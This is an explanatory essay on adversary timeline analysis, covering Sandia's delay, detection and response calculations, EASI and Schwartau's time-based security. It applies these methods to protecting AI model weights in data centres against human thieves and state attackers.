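# Adversary timeline analysis: delay, detection and response, and the protection of AI model weights

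## What the timeline rule says and what it would protect

Adversary timeline analysis is a method for judging whether defenders can stop an attack before the attacker finishes it. An analyst lists the steps an attacker would have to take, estimates how long each would take, and marks the step at which the defenders would notice. The analyst then compares the time the attacker would still need with the time the defenders need to respond. Engineers at Sandia, a US government laboratory in New Mexico, built the method for nuclear sites in the 1970s. In the 1990s the security consultant Winn Schwartau proposed a very similar rule for computer networks. AI companies could now use the method to protect model weights, which are files stored in data centres.

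### Delay, detection and response

The method rests on three times. Delay is the time that a barrier or a task costs the attacker, such as cutting through a fence or cracking a password. Detection time runs from the start of the attack until the defender knows about it. Response time runs from the alarm until the attack stops, and it includes the minutes that go on checking the alarm and passing it on. The defenders win if

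delay > detection time + response time.

Suppose thieves need 10 minutes to open a vault. When an alarm sounds, an operator takes 1 minute to confirm on camera that it is genuine, and the guards then need 6 minutes to reach the door, so the response time is 7 minutes. If the alarm sounds when the thieves first touch the vault, the guards arrive at minute 7, with 3 minutes to spare. With the same door and guards but a worse sensor, the thieves might work for 5 minutes before the alarm sounds. The guards would then arrive at minute 12, two minutes too late.

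The steel that held the thieves during those 5 minutes without an alarm did not help the defenders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) states the general principle in its 2021 handbook on protecting nuclear sites: delay can occur before detection, but only delay after the first detection helps the response. This is easy to overlook because a thicker wall looks like better security whether or not anyone is watching it. Suppose the vault's owner adds an outer wall that takes 5 minutes to break through.

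| Set-up | Total delay | Detection time | Delay left at the alarm | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault, alarm at first touch | 10 min | 0 min | 10 min | 7 min | +3 min |
| Vault, alarm after 5 minutes | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min | 7 min | −2 min |
| Outer wall without a sensor, then vault with alarm at first touch | 15 min | 5 min | 10 min | 7 min | +3 min |
| Outer wall with a sensor, then vault | 15 min | 0 min | 15 min | 7 min | +8 min |

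The wall increases the total delay by half, but without a sensor it does not change the margin. Adding a sensor to it lets the guards use all 5 minutes to respond.

Schwartau writes the rule as P > D + R, where P, D and R are the times for protection, detection and reaction. Sandia's engineers require that, at the moment of detection, the attacker still needs more time than the response does. For a single path, meaning one ordered set of steps to the goal, these conditions are the same. Subtracting D from both sides of Schwartau's inequality gives P − D > R, where P − D is the time the attacker still needs at detection.

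Unlike Schwartau's form, Sandia's gives a result that an analyst can mark on a floor plan. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), a chapter of Sandia's international training course, defines the critical detection point as the last place on a path where detection still leaves enough time to respond. The guards in the example need 7 of the 10 minutes, so the alarm has to sound before minute 3. If the vault has sensors that would trip at minutes 0, 2 and 5, the critical detection point is the sensor at minute 2, and detection there or earlier is called timely detection. The sensor at minute 5 may help the police afterwards, but it trips too late for the guards to save what is in the vault.

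The total is right only if the analyst counts every minute once. In the IAEA's handbook, detection is complete only when somebody has assessed the alarm and judged it to be a real attack. By that definition, the operator's minute at the camera is part of detection, so the vault's detection time is 1 minute and its response time is 6, which still add up to 7. If two departments each assume that the other has counted that minute, the calculated margin grows from 3 minutes to 4, but the guards arrive no sooner.

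A positive margin does not mean that the attack fails, either. Guards who reach the vault 3 minutes before the thieves would finish may find that the thieves are better armed. Matter separates interruption, in which enough responders arrive before the attack is complete, from neutralization, in which they defeat the attackers or drive them off. The inequality covers only interruption. Times also vary between attempts, and a real site has many paths, so Sandia's analysts use a probability of interruption for each path instead of the yes or no in the vault example.

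The two forms of the rule, one for physical protection and one for network security, have separate histories. *Safeguards Methodology Development History* (Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, 1979) dates Sandia's first models to 1974 and names the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the main sponsor. The commission wanted a consistent way to evaluate protection against a hypothetical attacker and a quantitative way to choose upgrades. Bennett's *EASI* (1977) described a version simple enough for a hand-held programmable calculator. Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978) included the rule in nearly its present form, as the probability of detecting an attacker before the time remaining falls below the time needed for a first response. Schwartau traces the network security form to a bar in Warsaw. He writes in Times Higher Education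 that his hosts were five hours late one February afternoon, and he and a companion worked out on napkins how one might measure network security. His later slides, *Analogue Network Security*, date the original model to 1994. He presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 1998, and published *Time-based security explained* in the journal *Computers & Security* that year and the book *Time Based Security* in 1999.

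### The system and the attacker it has to stop

Nuclear regulators apply the rule to a physical protection system. The IAEA uses this term for all the people, procedures and equipment that detect, delay and respond, including fences, vaults, cameras, door controls, the alarm station and the guards. If one function is missing, the other two cannot make up for it. For example, guards at a site with excellent sensors but no barriers would learn of a theft immediately but could not stop it.

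Such a system may also deter attackers. Sandia's 1978 design guide lists deterrence as a fourth function of nuclear safeguards but leaves it out of the analysis. The IAEA cautions that deterrence is hard to measure and that the absence of attacks on a site does not prove that the site deterred anyone. A record without attacks is therefore weak evidence for a certificate.

A delay time applies only to a particular attacker. Schwartau points out that a bank vault is rated by how long a given torch at a given temperature takes to burn through the metal. A thief with a better torch needs less time, and a thief who knows the combination needs almost none. Every calculation therefore starts from a description of the attacker, which at nuclear sites is officially called the design basis threat. Sandia's 1978 guide lists attributes including the number of attackers, their weapons, explosives and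 transport, their technical and military skills, their knowledge of the plant, and whether they would risk death or capture. Attacks on nuclear plants were too rare to supply this information, so the researchers studied terrorist assaults, robberies, burglaries and bombings instead. They also advised testing a design against a range of attackers to find the strength of attack at which the protection began to fail.

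Every design basis threat in Sandia's training course includes an insider, someone who already has authorised access. Matter calls the insider a formidable adversary because insiders can usually bypass some of the barriers altogether. A door that would delay an outsider for several minutes may not delay an employee at all.

### What a thief would take from a cluster

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them until the model gives useful output, and anyone who has them and the computing power to use them can run the model. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by a leader of a cross-industry group on AI security, describes weights as massive matrices that companies tend to store in data centres. At the time, some researchers also kept weights on laptops.

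A cluster of many linked computers, in one building or several, holds and runs the weights. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study, developers of the most advanced models use clusters of hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones: one for computing, one for storing data, one for connecting users and outside networks, and one for administrators to manage the rest. The draft does not cover the building, the site perimeter, the power and cooling systems or the staff. A timeline analyst has to include these, because an attacker may get into the site through one of them and finish the attack over the network.

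Weights are also kept in more than one place. They are in the chips' memory while the model runs and in saved files in the storage zone. During training, the company also saves checkpoints so it can restart after a fault, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes each checkpoint as a portable copy of the model. An analyst needs to map a thief's path to every copy, since a thief will prefer the worst-guarded one.

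An exact copy of the weights is as good as the original, because a computer that runs the same numbers through the same calculations has the same model. A thief avoids the cost of training, for which *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief also needs its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and computing power. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or fragments of words. The owner's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to the stolen copy, and Thiergart adds that a thief can remove the developer's safety training.

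A nuclear plant weighs and counts its material, and Sandia's 1978 guide treats that accounting as a source of detection for both a single theft and gradual theft in small amounts. Taking inventory doesn't reveal the theft of model weights, because copying leaves every file in place. Detection in the timeline therefore has to come from noticing the intruder, the copying, or the outgoing traffic.

The second is that nobody can take the weights back. Police who recover a stolen ingot know that the thief no longer has it, but police who seize a disk of stolen weights cannot know how many other copies exist, and seizing disks achieves little once a copy is on the public internet. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

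These differences determine when the clock stops. A nuclear thief has to get into the site and out again, so guards can still stop the thief at the gate. With weights, the attack is over when a complete, readable copy is beyond the defender's reach, even if the attacker is still logged in or standing in the server room. An arrest after that may punish the thief, but it doesn't count as a timely response in the inequality. Until then, the defender has one advantage, which is that a leading model fills terabytes, too much to memorise and hard to send out unnoticed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by proposing a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

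### RAND's security levels

AI companies have no official design basis threat, but many people in the field use RAND's 2024 scale as a stand-in. It grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. SL1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 should stop a competent lone hacker with several weeks and $10,000. SL4 should stop standard operations by leading state agencies, comparable to 100 specialists working for a year on $10 million.

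RAND's definition of SL3, reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers two quite different attackers. One is a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million and have no prior access to the company. The other is an insider with far fewer resources but real access, such as a senior researcher. RAND groups the two because robust defence against either costs about the same. Their timelines have little in common, because the outsiders have to get through every layer of security while the researcher starts behind most of them.

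At SL5 the attacker is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. RAND compares it to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion and can draw on infrastructure and access the state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues keep these figures in their 2026 draft standard. Those years don't count as delay, because the attacker can spend them at home, rehearsing on copies of the target's equipment and looking for unknown software flaws, before the defender has anything to detect. The timeline covers only the short final stretch, which the preparation is meant to shorten.

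RAND's wording is weaker for stronger attackers. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim of success against most operations of that kind. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 sites built to run already trained models. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software.

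RAND does not set times in minutes for any of the five levels. It based them on the literature and interviews with about thirty experts, and says the measures listed for each level are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A measured timeline might narrow that disagreement, because it would replace general opinions about strength with times for delay, detection and response that other people could check.

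Delay, detection and response are not equally easy to time. A company can time its own response in a drill. It can also stage attacks to see how fast its sensors pick them up, but the attack that matters may be one that nobody thought to stage, and IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside important US networks for months or even years. Engineers can time how long it takes to cut through a sample wall, but no such test is standard for the software around the weights, and Schwartau considered network protection unmeasurable. A certificate for a cluster would have to include a figure for each of the three against a named attacker, and it is unclear which of them anyone can measure well enough for that.

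## How the chance of interrupting an attack is calculated

The vault in the example had one barrier and one way in, but a data centre has a fence, several doors, walls that a saw can cut, and sensors that miss some of the people who pass them. To find the probability of interruption for such a site, Sandia's analysts draw it as a set of layers, list the paths through them, and give every barrier a delay and a detection probability. On each path they find the critical detection point and multiply the chances that each sensor up to that point misses the attacker. The product is the chance that no alarm sounds in time, and one minus the product is the probability of interruption.

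### Drawing the site as layers

Analysts call the drawing an adversary sequence diagram. It shows the site as areas nested around the target, such as the grounds, the building, a room and a locked enclosure. A protection layer separates each area from the next. The layer consists of everything an attacker could go through, over or under, such as doors, walls, fences, windows, ducts and tunnels. To reach the target, the attacker has to get past one element in every layer.

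An intruder at the sample site in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* has to cross five layers to reach the target, a floor vault. The first can be crossed at a gate or a fence, and the second at an entrance for people, an entrance for vehicles or a fenced zone with sensors. The intruder can then enter the building through either of two doors or the outer wall, enter a room through a door or a wall, and reach the vault through another door or wall. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out and could leave by a different route, so there are 72 × 72 = 5,184 possible round trips.

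Analysts simplify the diagram where they can. They merge two identical doors into one element, drop a layer that offers almost no protection, and use one average or minimum distance from the fence for all the doors. A missing element does more harm than these shortcuts. In a variant of the sample site, the enclosure shares a wall with the main part of the building, so an attacker can cut through the wall without entering the room. This wall, which analysts draw as a "jump", adds 18 paths. Software searches only the elements on the diagram, so if an analyst forgets the wall, those paths won't appear in the results.

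The analyst then lists the ways to get past each element, by force, stealth or deceit, and assigns each way a delay and a detection probability. The figures come from tests of barriers and sensors or from engineers' judgement. In one of the course's examples, a saboteur who forces an outer door takes 84 seconds and has a 0.6 chance of setting off an alarm. A stolen credential would cut the time to 20 seconds but raise the chance of detection to 0.9. The probability of interruption over the whole path is 0.64 with force and 0.91 with the credential, so forcing the door is the better choice for the saboteur.

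The probability of detection is the chance that the sensor reacts, times the chance that the signal reaches the alarm station, times the chance that the operator recognises a real attack. If the sensor reacts to 95 percent of intruders, the line works 99 percent of the time, and the operator recognises 90 percent of real alarms, the probability of detection is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.85.

### One path to the drives

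Suppose thieves want to steal drives that hold an unencrypted copy of a company's model weights. The drives are in a locked cage in a data centre. The thieves plan to cut the fence, force the outer door, saw through an inner wall, break into the cage and pull out the drives. The figures below are invented, and they assume that each sensor can detect the thieves only at the moment they start on its barrier.

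| Task | Chance of detection | Delay | Time still needed when the task starts | Chance of no alarm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the fence | 0.5 | 10 s | 550 s | 0.5 |
| Force the outer door | 0.9 | 60 s | 540 s | 0.05 |
| Saw through the inner wall | 0.5 | 180 s | 480 s | 0.025 |
| Break into the cage | 0.9 | 240 s | 300 s | 0.0025 |
| Remove the drives | 0 | 60 s | 60 s | 0.0025 |

The guards need 320 seconds from the alarm, close to the 319 seconds that an armed team needs by car at the fictional nuclear institute in Sandia's course.

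To find the critical detection point, the analyst starts at the drives and adds up the delays outwards until the total exceeds the response time. Removing the drives takes 60 seconds, and the cage brings the total to 300 seconds, which is still too short. The inner wall brings it to 480, so the inner wall is the critical detection point. The chance that the sensors at the fence, the door and the wall all miss the thieves is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The probability of interruption is therefore 0.975, and one such attack in 40 would succeed.

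The cage's sensor is one of the two best on the path, but it doesn't raise the probability of interruption, because when it reacts the thieves need only 300 more seconds and the guards need 320. The cage's steel is essential, though. Without the cage, the whole job would take 310 seconds, and the guards would arrive too late even if the fence sensor detected the thieves at the first cut. Fixing the drives more firmly, so that removing them took 21 seconds longer, would give the guards enough time to respond to the cage's sensor and raise the probability of interruption to 0.9975. In general, sensors are most useful on the outside of a site, and delay is most useful near the target.

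The probability of interruption falls in steps as the guards' response time increases. At 500 seconds, the critical detection point moves out to the door and the probability is 0.95. At 545 seconds, only detection at the fence is early enough, and the probability is 0.5. Above 550 seconds, it is zero. At the fictional institute, the same team needs 494 seconds on foot, so without a car, one of the three useful sensors on this path would detect the attacker too late.

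The result also depends on when each sensor reacts. If every sensor reacted only after the thieves had got through its barrier, as one behind a wall might, the alarm at the wall would leave 300 seconds, too little for either response. The probability of interruption would drop from 0.975 to 0.95 with the 320-second response, and from 0.95 to 0.5 with the 500-second response. Sandia's instructors advise analysts who are unsure to assume that a sensor reacts at the end of the delay, because that assumption favours the attacker.

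Multiplying the three chances of a miss is correct only if the sensors fail independently. An attacker who disables the alarm station, for example, makes all of them ineffective at once.

### The weakest path sets the rating

Analysts rate a site by the attack path with the lowest probability of interruption. They assume that the attacker knows every delay, every detection probability and the guards' response time, and uses this to choose a path and tactics. This attacker tries to avoid detection until the critical detection point, however long that takes, then hurries and ignores the alarms.

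Suppose the thieves could also arrive as a delivery crew, with a 0.1 chance of detection at the gate and 0.2 at the loading dock, and then face the same inner wall, cage and drives. The inner wall would still be the critical detection point, and the probability of interruption would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The data centre's rating would fall from 0.975 to 0.64, and a better fence would not raise it.

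Checking every path by hand is impractical, so analysts use software. Snell's *Path ANalysis* describes PANL, a Sandia program that generates each path through the diagram, calculates its probability of interruption and keeps track of the lowest. Sandia uses it mainly to teach how the US Department of Energy's more complex software works. For each element, PANL gives the lowest result on any path that uses it and the lowest on any path that avoids it. At the data centre, the lowest result on paths that avoid the outer door is 0.64, so a new sensor on that door could not raise the rating.

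*PathTrace*, a newer program from Sandia National Laboratories, uses a floor plan or aerial image instead of the diagram. The user sets the scale from a known length, such as a fence, then fills a grid of cells with barriers, detection areas, jumps and targets. The program searches the grid for the most vulnerable, the quickest and the stealthiest paths. Because the grid is to scale, the program can account for walking distances that the diagram simplifies.

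The search can be no more accurate than its inputs. Snell and the other instructors of the 2007 course tell analysts to use the probability of interruption to rank paths, and to treat it as a measure of protection only after field tests have confirmed it and the analysts have estimated how a fight would end. If every path scores very high, the instructors advise rechecking the inputs, which are probably too optimistic. A certificate for a cluster would need to follow the same rules, since a figure of 0.975 looks equally precise whether its inputs came from tests or from guesses.

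### Letting the times vary

So far we have assumed that the thieves need exactly 180 seconds to get through the wall and the guards need exactly 320 seconds to respond. Bennett's EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) lets both times vary and calculates the chance that an alarm leaves the guards enough time.

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the mathematics. Let T be the time the attacker still needs when a sensor reacts, and R the response time. EASI treats both as independent and normally distributed, which means that their values form a bell curve around an average. The difference T − R then also follows a bell curve, and the guards are in time whenever it is above zero. The chance of that is

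P(in time) = Φ( (mean of T − mean of R) / √(variance of T + variance of R) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. For the calculators, Bennett and Sasser replaced Φ(z) with e^(1.7z) / (1 + e^(1.7z)), which is never off by more than 0.01.

At the inner wall, the thieves need another 480 seconds on average, and the guards take an average of 320 seconds to respond. For classroom use, Sandia sets the standard deviation of every time at 30 percent of its average, which gives 144 seconds for the thieves and 96 for the guards. The average margin of 160 seconds is 0.92 of the combined standard deviation of 173 seconds, so the chance that the guards arrive in time is Φ(0.92), or about 0.82. They would arrive too late almost one time in five, even though the alarm is timely under the simple method.

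That calculation treats the 480 seconds as a single task. EASI treats the wall, the cage and the drives as separate tasks and adds their variances. Slow work on one task then tends to cancel out quick work on another, so the standard deviation falls from 144 to 92 seconds, and the chance that the guards arrive in time is 89 percent. Which figure is right depends on why the times vary. If they vary because of accidents, such as a broken blade or a jammed door, the tasks are independent and 89 percent is right. If they vary because of the crew's skill and tools, a crew that is quick at the wall will also be quick at the cage, and the chance is closer to 82 percent.

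EASI then combines the sensors. The chance of an alarm at a sensor is its detection probability times the chance that the message gets through to the guards. For each sensor, the analyst multiplies the chance that the *first* alarm comes there by the chance that the guards are then in time, and adds up the products:

P(interruption) = Σ P(first alarm at sensor i) × P(in time from sensor i).

For the thieves' path, with perfect communication, this gives the following.

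| Where the first alarm comes | Chance of that | In time, fixed times | In time, independent tasks | In time, fully linked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Outer door | 0.45 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Inner wall | 0.025 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Cage | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| **Probability of interruption** | | **0.975** | **0.938** | **0.869** |

The cage's sensor now adds about one percentage point to the probability of interruption, because the guards are sometimes faster than their average and the thieves sometimes slower than theirs. One Sandia exercise requires students to reach a probability of at least 0.94. The protection along the thieves' path meets that threshold when task times are fixed, narrowly misses it when they vary independently and clearly misses it when they vary together, although the barriers, sensors and average times are the same in all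 three cases.

Bennett and Sasser's example shows how EASI can guide spending. A saboteur crosses a yard under a television camera that has a 0.3 chance of detecting the intrusion, then goes through two locked doors whose sensors each have a 0.97 chance of detecting it. The guards take 4 minutes on average to respond. The probability of interruption is only 0.35, because the saboteur is just 3.6 minutes from the target at the first door. Raising the camera's detection probability to 0.8 increases the result to 0.75. Halving the response time instead increases it to 0.91, because an alarm at the first door then usually gives the guards enough time.

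EASI still appears in an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, but Sandia's 2007 course used a simplified version called VEASI, which goes back to fixed times. To recover some of the lost realism, the analyst enters a response time that the guards can reliably meet instead of their average. If the guards average 320 seconds with a standard deviation of 96, they will arrive within about 478 seconds 95 percent of the time. Entering 478 keeps the inner wall as the critical detection point with 2 seconds to spare, and the chance of interruption is still 0.975. At 97 percent confidence, the response time would be just over 500 seconds and the chance of interruption would be 0.95. Neither VEASI result accounts for thieves who work faster than average.

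### Uneven times and uncertain probabilities

EASI's bell curve is symmetrical, so a crew is as likely to be a minute faster than average as a minute slower, but real attack times may not follow that pattern. Suppose four crews in five bring ordinary saws and need 210 seconds for the wall and 280 for the cage. The fifth crew has a much better saw and needs 60 and 80. The average times are still 180 and 240 seconds. The ordinary crews face a probability of interruption of 0.9975, because the cage's sensor now detects them early enough for the response to arrive in time. The well-equipped crew needs only 270 seconds for the entire path, so it always finishes before the 320-second response arrives. Over all crews the probability of interruption is about 0.80, whereas a calculation that uses the average times gives 0.975.

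Monte Carlo simulation can handle uneven times like these. A computer draws a time for every task and for the guards from distributions the analyst has chosen, randomly selects which sensors react, and records whether the guards arrive first. After 10,000 runs, the share in which they do is a good estimate of the probability of interruption. The simulation can also link the task times by drawing the crew's skill first and letting it affect every barrier. However, it cannot determine the distributions themselves. With little test data, analysts have often used a triangular distribution set by the fastest, most likely and slowest times, which is itself a guess about the rare, fast attacker who matters most.

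Detection probabilities are also uncertain, and neither EASI nor a plain simulation of the times accounts for this. A value of 0.9 for the outer door might rest on 18 alarms in 20 trials or on 1,800 in 2,000. Bayesian methods distinguish these cases by starting with a range of plausible values and narrowing it with the test results. With 18 alarms in 20 trials, and no prior opinion about the sensor, there is a 5 percent chance that the true detection probability is below about 0.73. At 0.73, the thieves' path would score 0.93 with fixed times, instead of 0.975. A certificate could therefore state a range, or a value that the protection exceeds with 95 percent confidence. A buyer or regulator could tell from the width of the range how much testing was done.

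### Whether the guards win

All of these figures concern whether the defenders arrive in time. The probability of neutralization is the share of fights that the defenders would win if the same fight happened many times. Sandia's course illustrates this with one guard and one attacker who shoot at each other simultaneously, each with a 0.5 chance of hitting, until at least one falls. The guard wins two times in three, because an exchange that kills both still stops the attack and so counts as a win.

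Analysts estimate the probability of neutralization from expert opinion, tables, simulated battles or force-on-force exercises, in which guards fight a mock attack. The simplest models are very rough. The software for the 2007 course based its estimate on the number of fighters, their weapons and their arrival times, and counted one handgun as two batons and one automatic rifle as two handguns.

System effectiveness is the chance that the protection defeats the attack, and the usual formula is

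system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization.

Snell (2014) gives an example in which the probability of interruption is 0.71 and ten guards face seven attackers. In his table, the guards' chance of winning is 0.9, so the system's effectiveness is 0.71 × 0.9, or 0.64. With only four guards, the chance of winning is 0.06, so the system's effectiveness could not exceed 0.06 even if the guards always arrived in time.

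In Sandia's 2007 course, Matter calls the method of calculating the two probabilities separately for a path and multiplying them "now-discredited". The course taught it anyway because the better method would have taken too long. According to Matter, analysts in current practice add detail to a path until it becomes a full scenario, then simulate the whole attack to estimate system effectiveness directly.

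Matter's slide gives no explicit reason for the word, but the rest of the course makes the problem clear. A path lists the barriers the attackers defeat and the means they use. The outcome of a fight depends on much more, such as where each attacker is standing at a given moment, who is waiting for whom and what they are carrying. Simple models leave all that out. One that Sandia describes treats the two sides as lines of soldiers firing volleys, as armies did in the 1700s.

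Multiplying the probabilities of interruption and neutralization also hides a link between them, because an early alarm brings more guards to the fight. At the course's fictional institute, five guards arrive 319 seconds after an alarm and five more after about 499. If the data-centre thieves set off the fence sensor, they still need 550 seconds, so all ten guards arrive in time. If the first alarm comes at the inner wall, they need 480 seconds and meet only five guards. No single probability of neutralization fits both cases. Using one would cause little error on this path, because only one attack in 40 sets off its first alarm at the wall. At a site with no sensors on the fence or the outer door, every timely alarm would come at the wall, and a calculation that assumed ten guards would always count five too many.

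The formula holds as long as the probability of neutralization is a true average over all the ways the guards might arrive. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) still used it to define system effectiveness in training slides. The error comes from taking the probability of neutralization from a separate, cruder model with its own assumptions about the attack. Analysts had seen the need for a better method well before 2007. In *Determining System Effectiveness Against Outsiders Using Assess*, Snell, Gardner and Paulus (1991) accounted for the interaction between delay and the guards' fight when calculating the probability of a "system win" on a single path.

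In his 2014 slides, Snell gives each detection point its own chance that the guards arrive in time and its own chance that they win. He then sums the results as EASI does, weighting each by the chance that no earlier sensor has reacted. At the third of the five detection points in his example, the attackers need about as long to finish as the guards need to arrive, so he sets the chance of timely arrival at 0.5. The system's effectiveness comes out at 0.56. Under the older method, an analyst would have to treat the third point as either timely or late. With a probability of neutralization of 0.9, effectiveness would be 0.77 if the point were treated as timely and 0.37 if it were treated as late.

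Some analysts replace most of the arithmetic with ratings, using the method described in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*. Experts rate each step of a scenario from very low to very high for detection, assessment of the alarm, timely arrival of the guards and the fight. A step's score is its lowest rating, and the scenario's score is that of its best step, because one good chance to stop the attackers is enough. In the report's example, five attackers raid a storeroom and escape in 155 seconds, while the guards need 140, and the site scores very low. Adding cameras, a second hardened door and restraints on the containers lengthens the raid to 240 seconds and raises the score to very high.

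The instructors at Oak Ridge prefer ratings in words for their workshop, partly because calculated results can suggest more accuracy than the data support. Snell shows that ratings in words can also mislead. They can overstate a chance: three elements with a probability of 0.55 each rate as medium, and so does the step they make up, but the chance that all three succeed is 0.17, which is very low. They can also understate it. Six independent chances of 0.35 each rate as low, and so does the whole scenario, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent. His rule of thumb is that words and numbers may disagree once a scenario has more than three or four steps, and the thieves' path to the drives has five.

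## Time-based security in computer networks

Schwartau saw no way to rate network protection in minutes, the way testers rate safes, so he proposed setting it to zero. The defender then measures how long detection and reaction take and treats the total as the time an intruder has to do damage.

### Why Schwartau sets protection to zero

In slides for the 2015 Hack in Paris conference, Schwartau asked his audience to rate their firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the outside world, from 0 to 10. He then listed reasons not to rely on the ratings. At a panel reported by IT World Canada, he said "You can't measure a firewall", because a user can disable all its protection by pressing one wrong button. In a summary of his model on the bookseller AbeBooks's site, he credits the idea to conversations with Bob Ayers, formerly of the US Defense Information Systems Agency. He also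 challenges readers to name one company that would accept legal responsibility for losses if its product failed.

An article by Schwartau in Cyber Defense Magazine gives further reasons to assume, as a precaution, that protection time is zero. Administrators do not know every way in and out of their networks, and they turn controls off for maintenance and forget to turn them on again. New flaws appear daily, and a test shows the state of the network only at the moment of the test. Nobody can therefore vouch for a positive number. Zero may also be correct for an intruder with a stolen password. Verizon's 2026 breach report, quoted in Empirical Security's *How to Deal with Speed*, attributes 13 percent of breaches to abused credentials.

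His example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. One blow with a hammer lets the robbers in, so P = 0. The noise triggers the alarm within a second, so D = 1 second. The system then takes 20 seconds to call the police, who take 20 seconds to assess the call and 20 more to send a car. The car needs between 1 and 4 minutes to arrive. The robbers plan for the fastest car, so R = 120 seconds and D + R = 121 seconds.

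That figure is useful to the robbers, who want to leave before the earliest possible car arrives. To estimate how much the shop could lose, the owner should allow for the slowest car. On Schwartau's numbers, that gives the robbers 301 seconds, about two and a half times as long.

With P at zero, the rule P > D + R can never hold, because detection and reaction always take some time. The shop fails the test however good its alarm is. Schwartau therefore replaces the test with a quantity, the exposure time E:

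if P = 0, then E = D + R.

Exposure time is how long an intruder can act before somebody stops them. It has no pass or fail threshold, but a site can shorten it, and Schwartau's stated goal is to bring detection time (D), reaction time (R) and exposure time (E) as close to zero as possible. He leaves the remaining exposure to risk analysts and insurers, who can work out, for example, what robbers could take in two minutes and whether the business can bear the loss.

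The same calculation for a network gives a longer time. Suppose a detection system recognises an attack in 10 seconds. Schwartau allows 2 minutes to notify the person on duty, 5 minutes for that person to get to where they can act, and 2 minutes to fix the problem, so E is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He calls the 5 minutes generous, and says that notification alone sometimes takes 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

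His slides apply exposure time to individual files. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the connection speed. At 100 megabytes per second, a 100-megabyte file takes one second to copy, so it is vulnerable if E is longer than one second. In 9 minutes and 10 seconds, an intruder could take 55 gigabytes. For data theft, copying time is a delay that the defender can calculate even if the firewall provides no protection.

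### Timing detection and reaction

A reviewer for the security site Attrition liked the simple equations in Schwartau's 1999 book but found no grounded method for applying them to a working network. *Measure Your Security*, an excerpt from a later Schwartau book, gives one. The tester injects hostile code that the detector should recognise, starts a clock, and stops it when the detector raises an alert. A second clock times the reaction until the remedy is complete, and E is the sum of the two times. Schwartau tells testers to vary the difficulty, include the people in the process, and repeat the test on the live network, since a product that works in the lab may fail there. At one financial firm, his team found that network collisions were keeping some security products from working properly. The firm had never tested how the products affected its traffic.

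The slides for Hack in Paris include a sample table of planned reactions, with the time the defender wanted for each and the time that measurement gave. Four of the rows are:

| Event | Planned reaction | Desired time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong passwords | Disable the account and notify an administrator | 1 s | 0.94 s |
| Scan of several ports | Start tracing the source | 0.25 s | 1.5 s |
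| Attempt to breach the firewall | Block the source automatically | 0.1 s | 2.7 s |
| Attack on several sites | Shut down the network | 3 s | 2 days |

If an organization takes two days to react to an attack, detecting it quickly makes little difference. Schwartau calls reaction the most neglected part of security, and says he has seen companies almost come to a halt during an attack because they had no policy for responding. He advises administrators to get management's agreement in advance, so that when they detect a given event they can act first and call their managers and lawyers afterwards.

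*The Speed of Security* (Schneier, 2003) cites the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program that infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers on the internet within 10 minutes. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many administrators had not installed it. An administrator with Schwartau's exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds would have finished the repair at about the time the worm finished spreading. Schneier concludes that trained people have to watch the sensors around the clock.

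Faster reactions can also do harm, which exposure time does not measure. *Does Reliable Real Time Detection Demand Prevention?* (2017), a TaoSecurity blog post, prefers a full alert after 30 minutes to a partial one immediately. By Schwartau's sum, that choice adds 30 minutes to the exposure unless the fuller alert shortens the reaction by as much, but the wait may keep the defender from shutting down a healthy system. Schwartau considers organisations where tens of thousands of people each touch thousands of events a year, for a total of at least 10 million. A detector that wrongly flagged one event in 1,000 would raise at least 27 false alarms a day. He suggests acting only when two different detectors agree, which makes alarms more trustworthy but means waiting for the slower detector.

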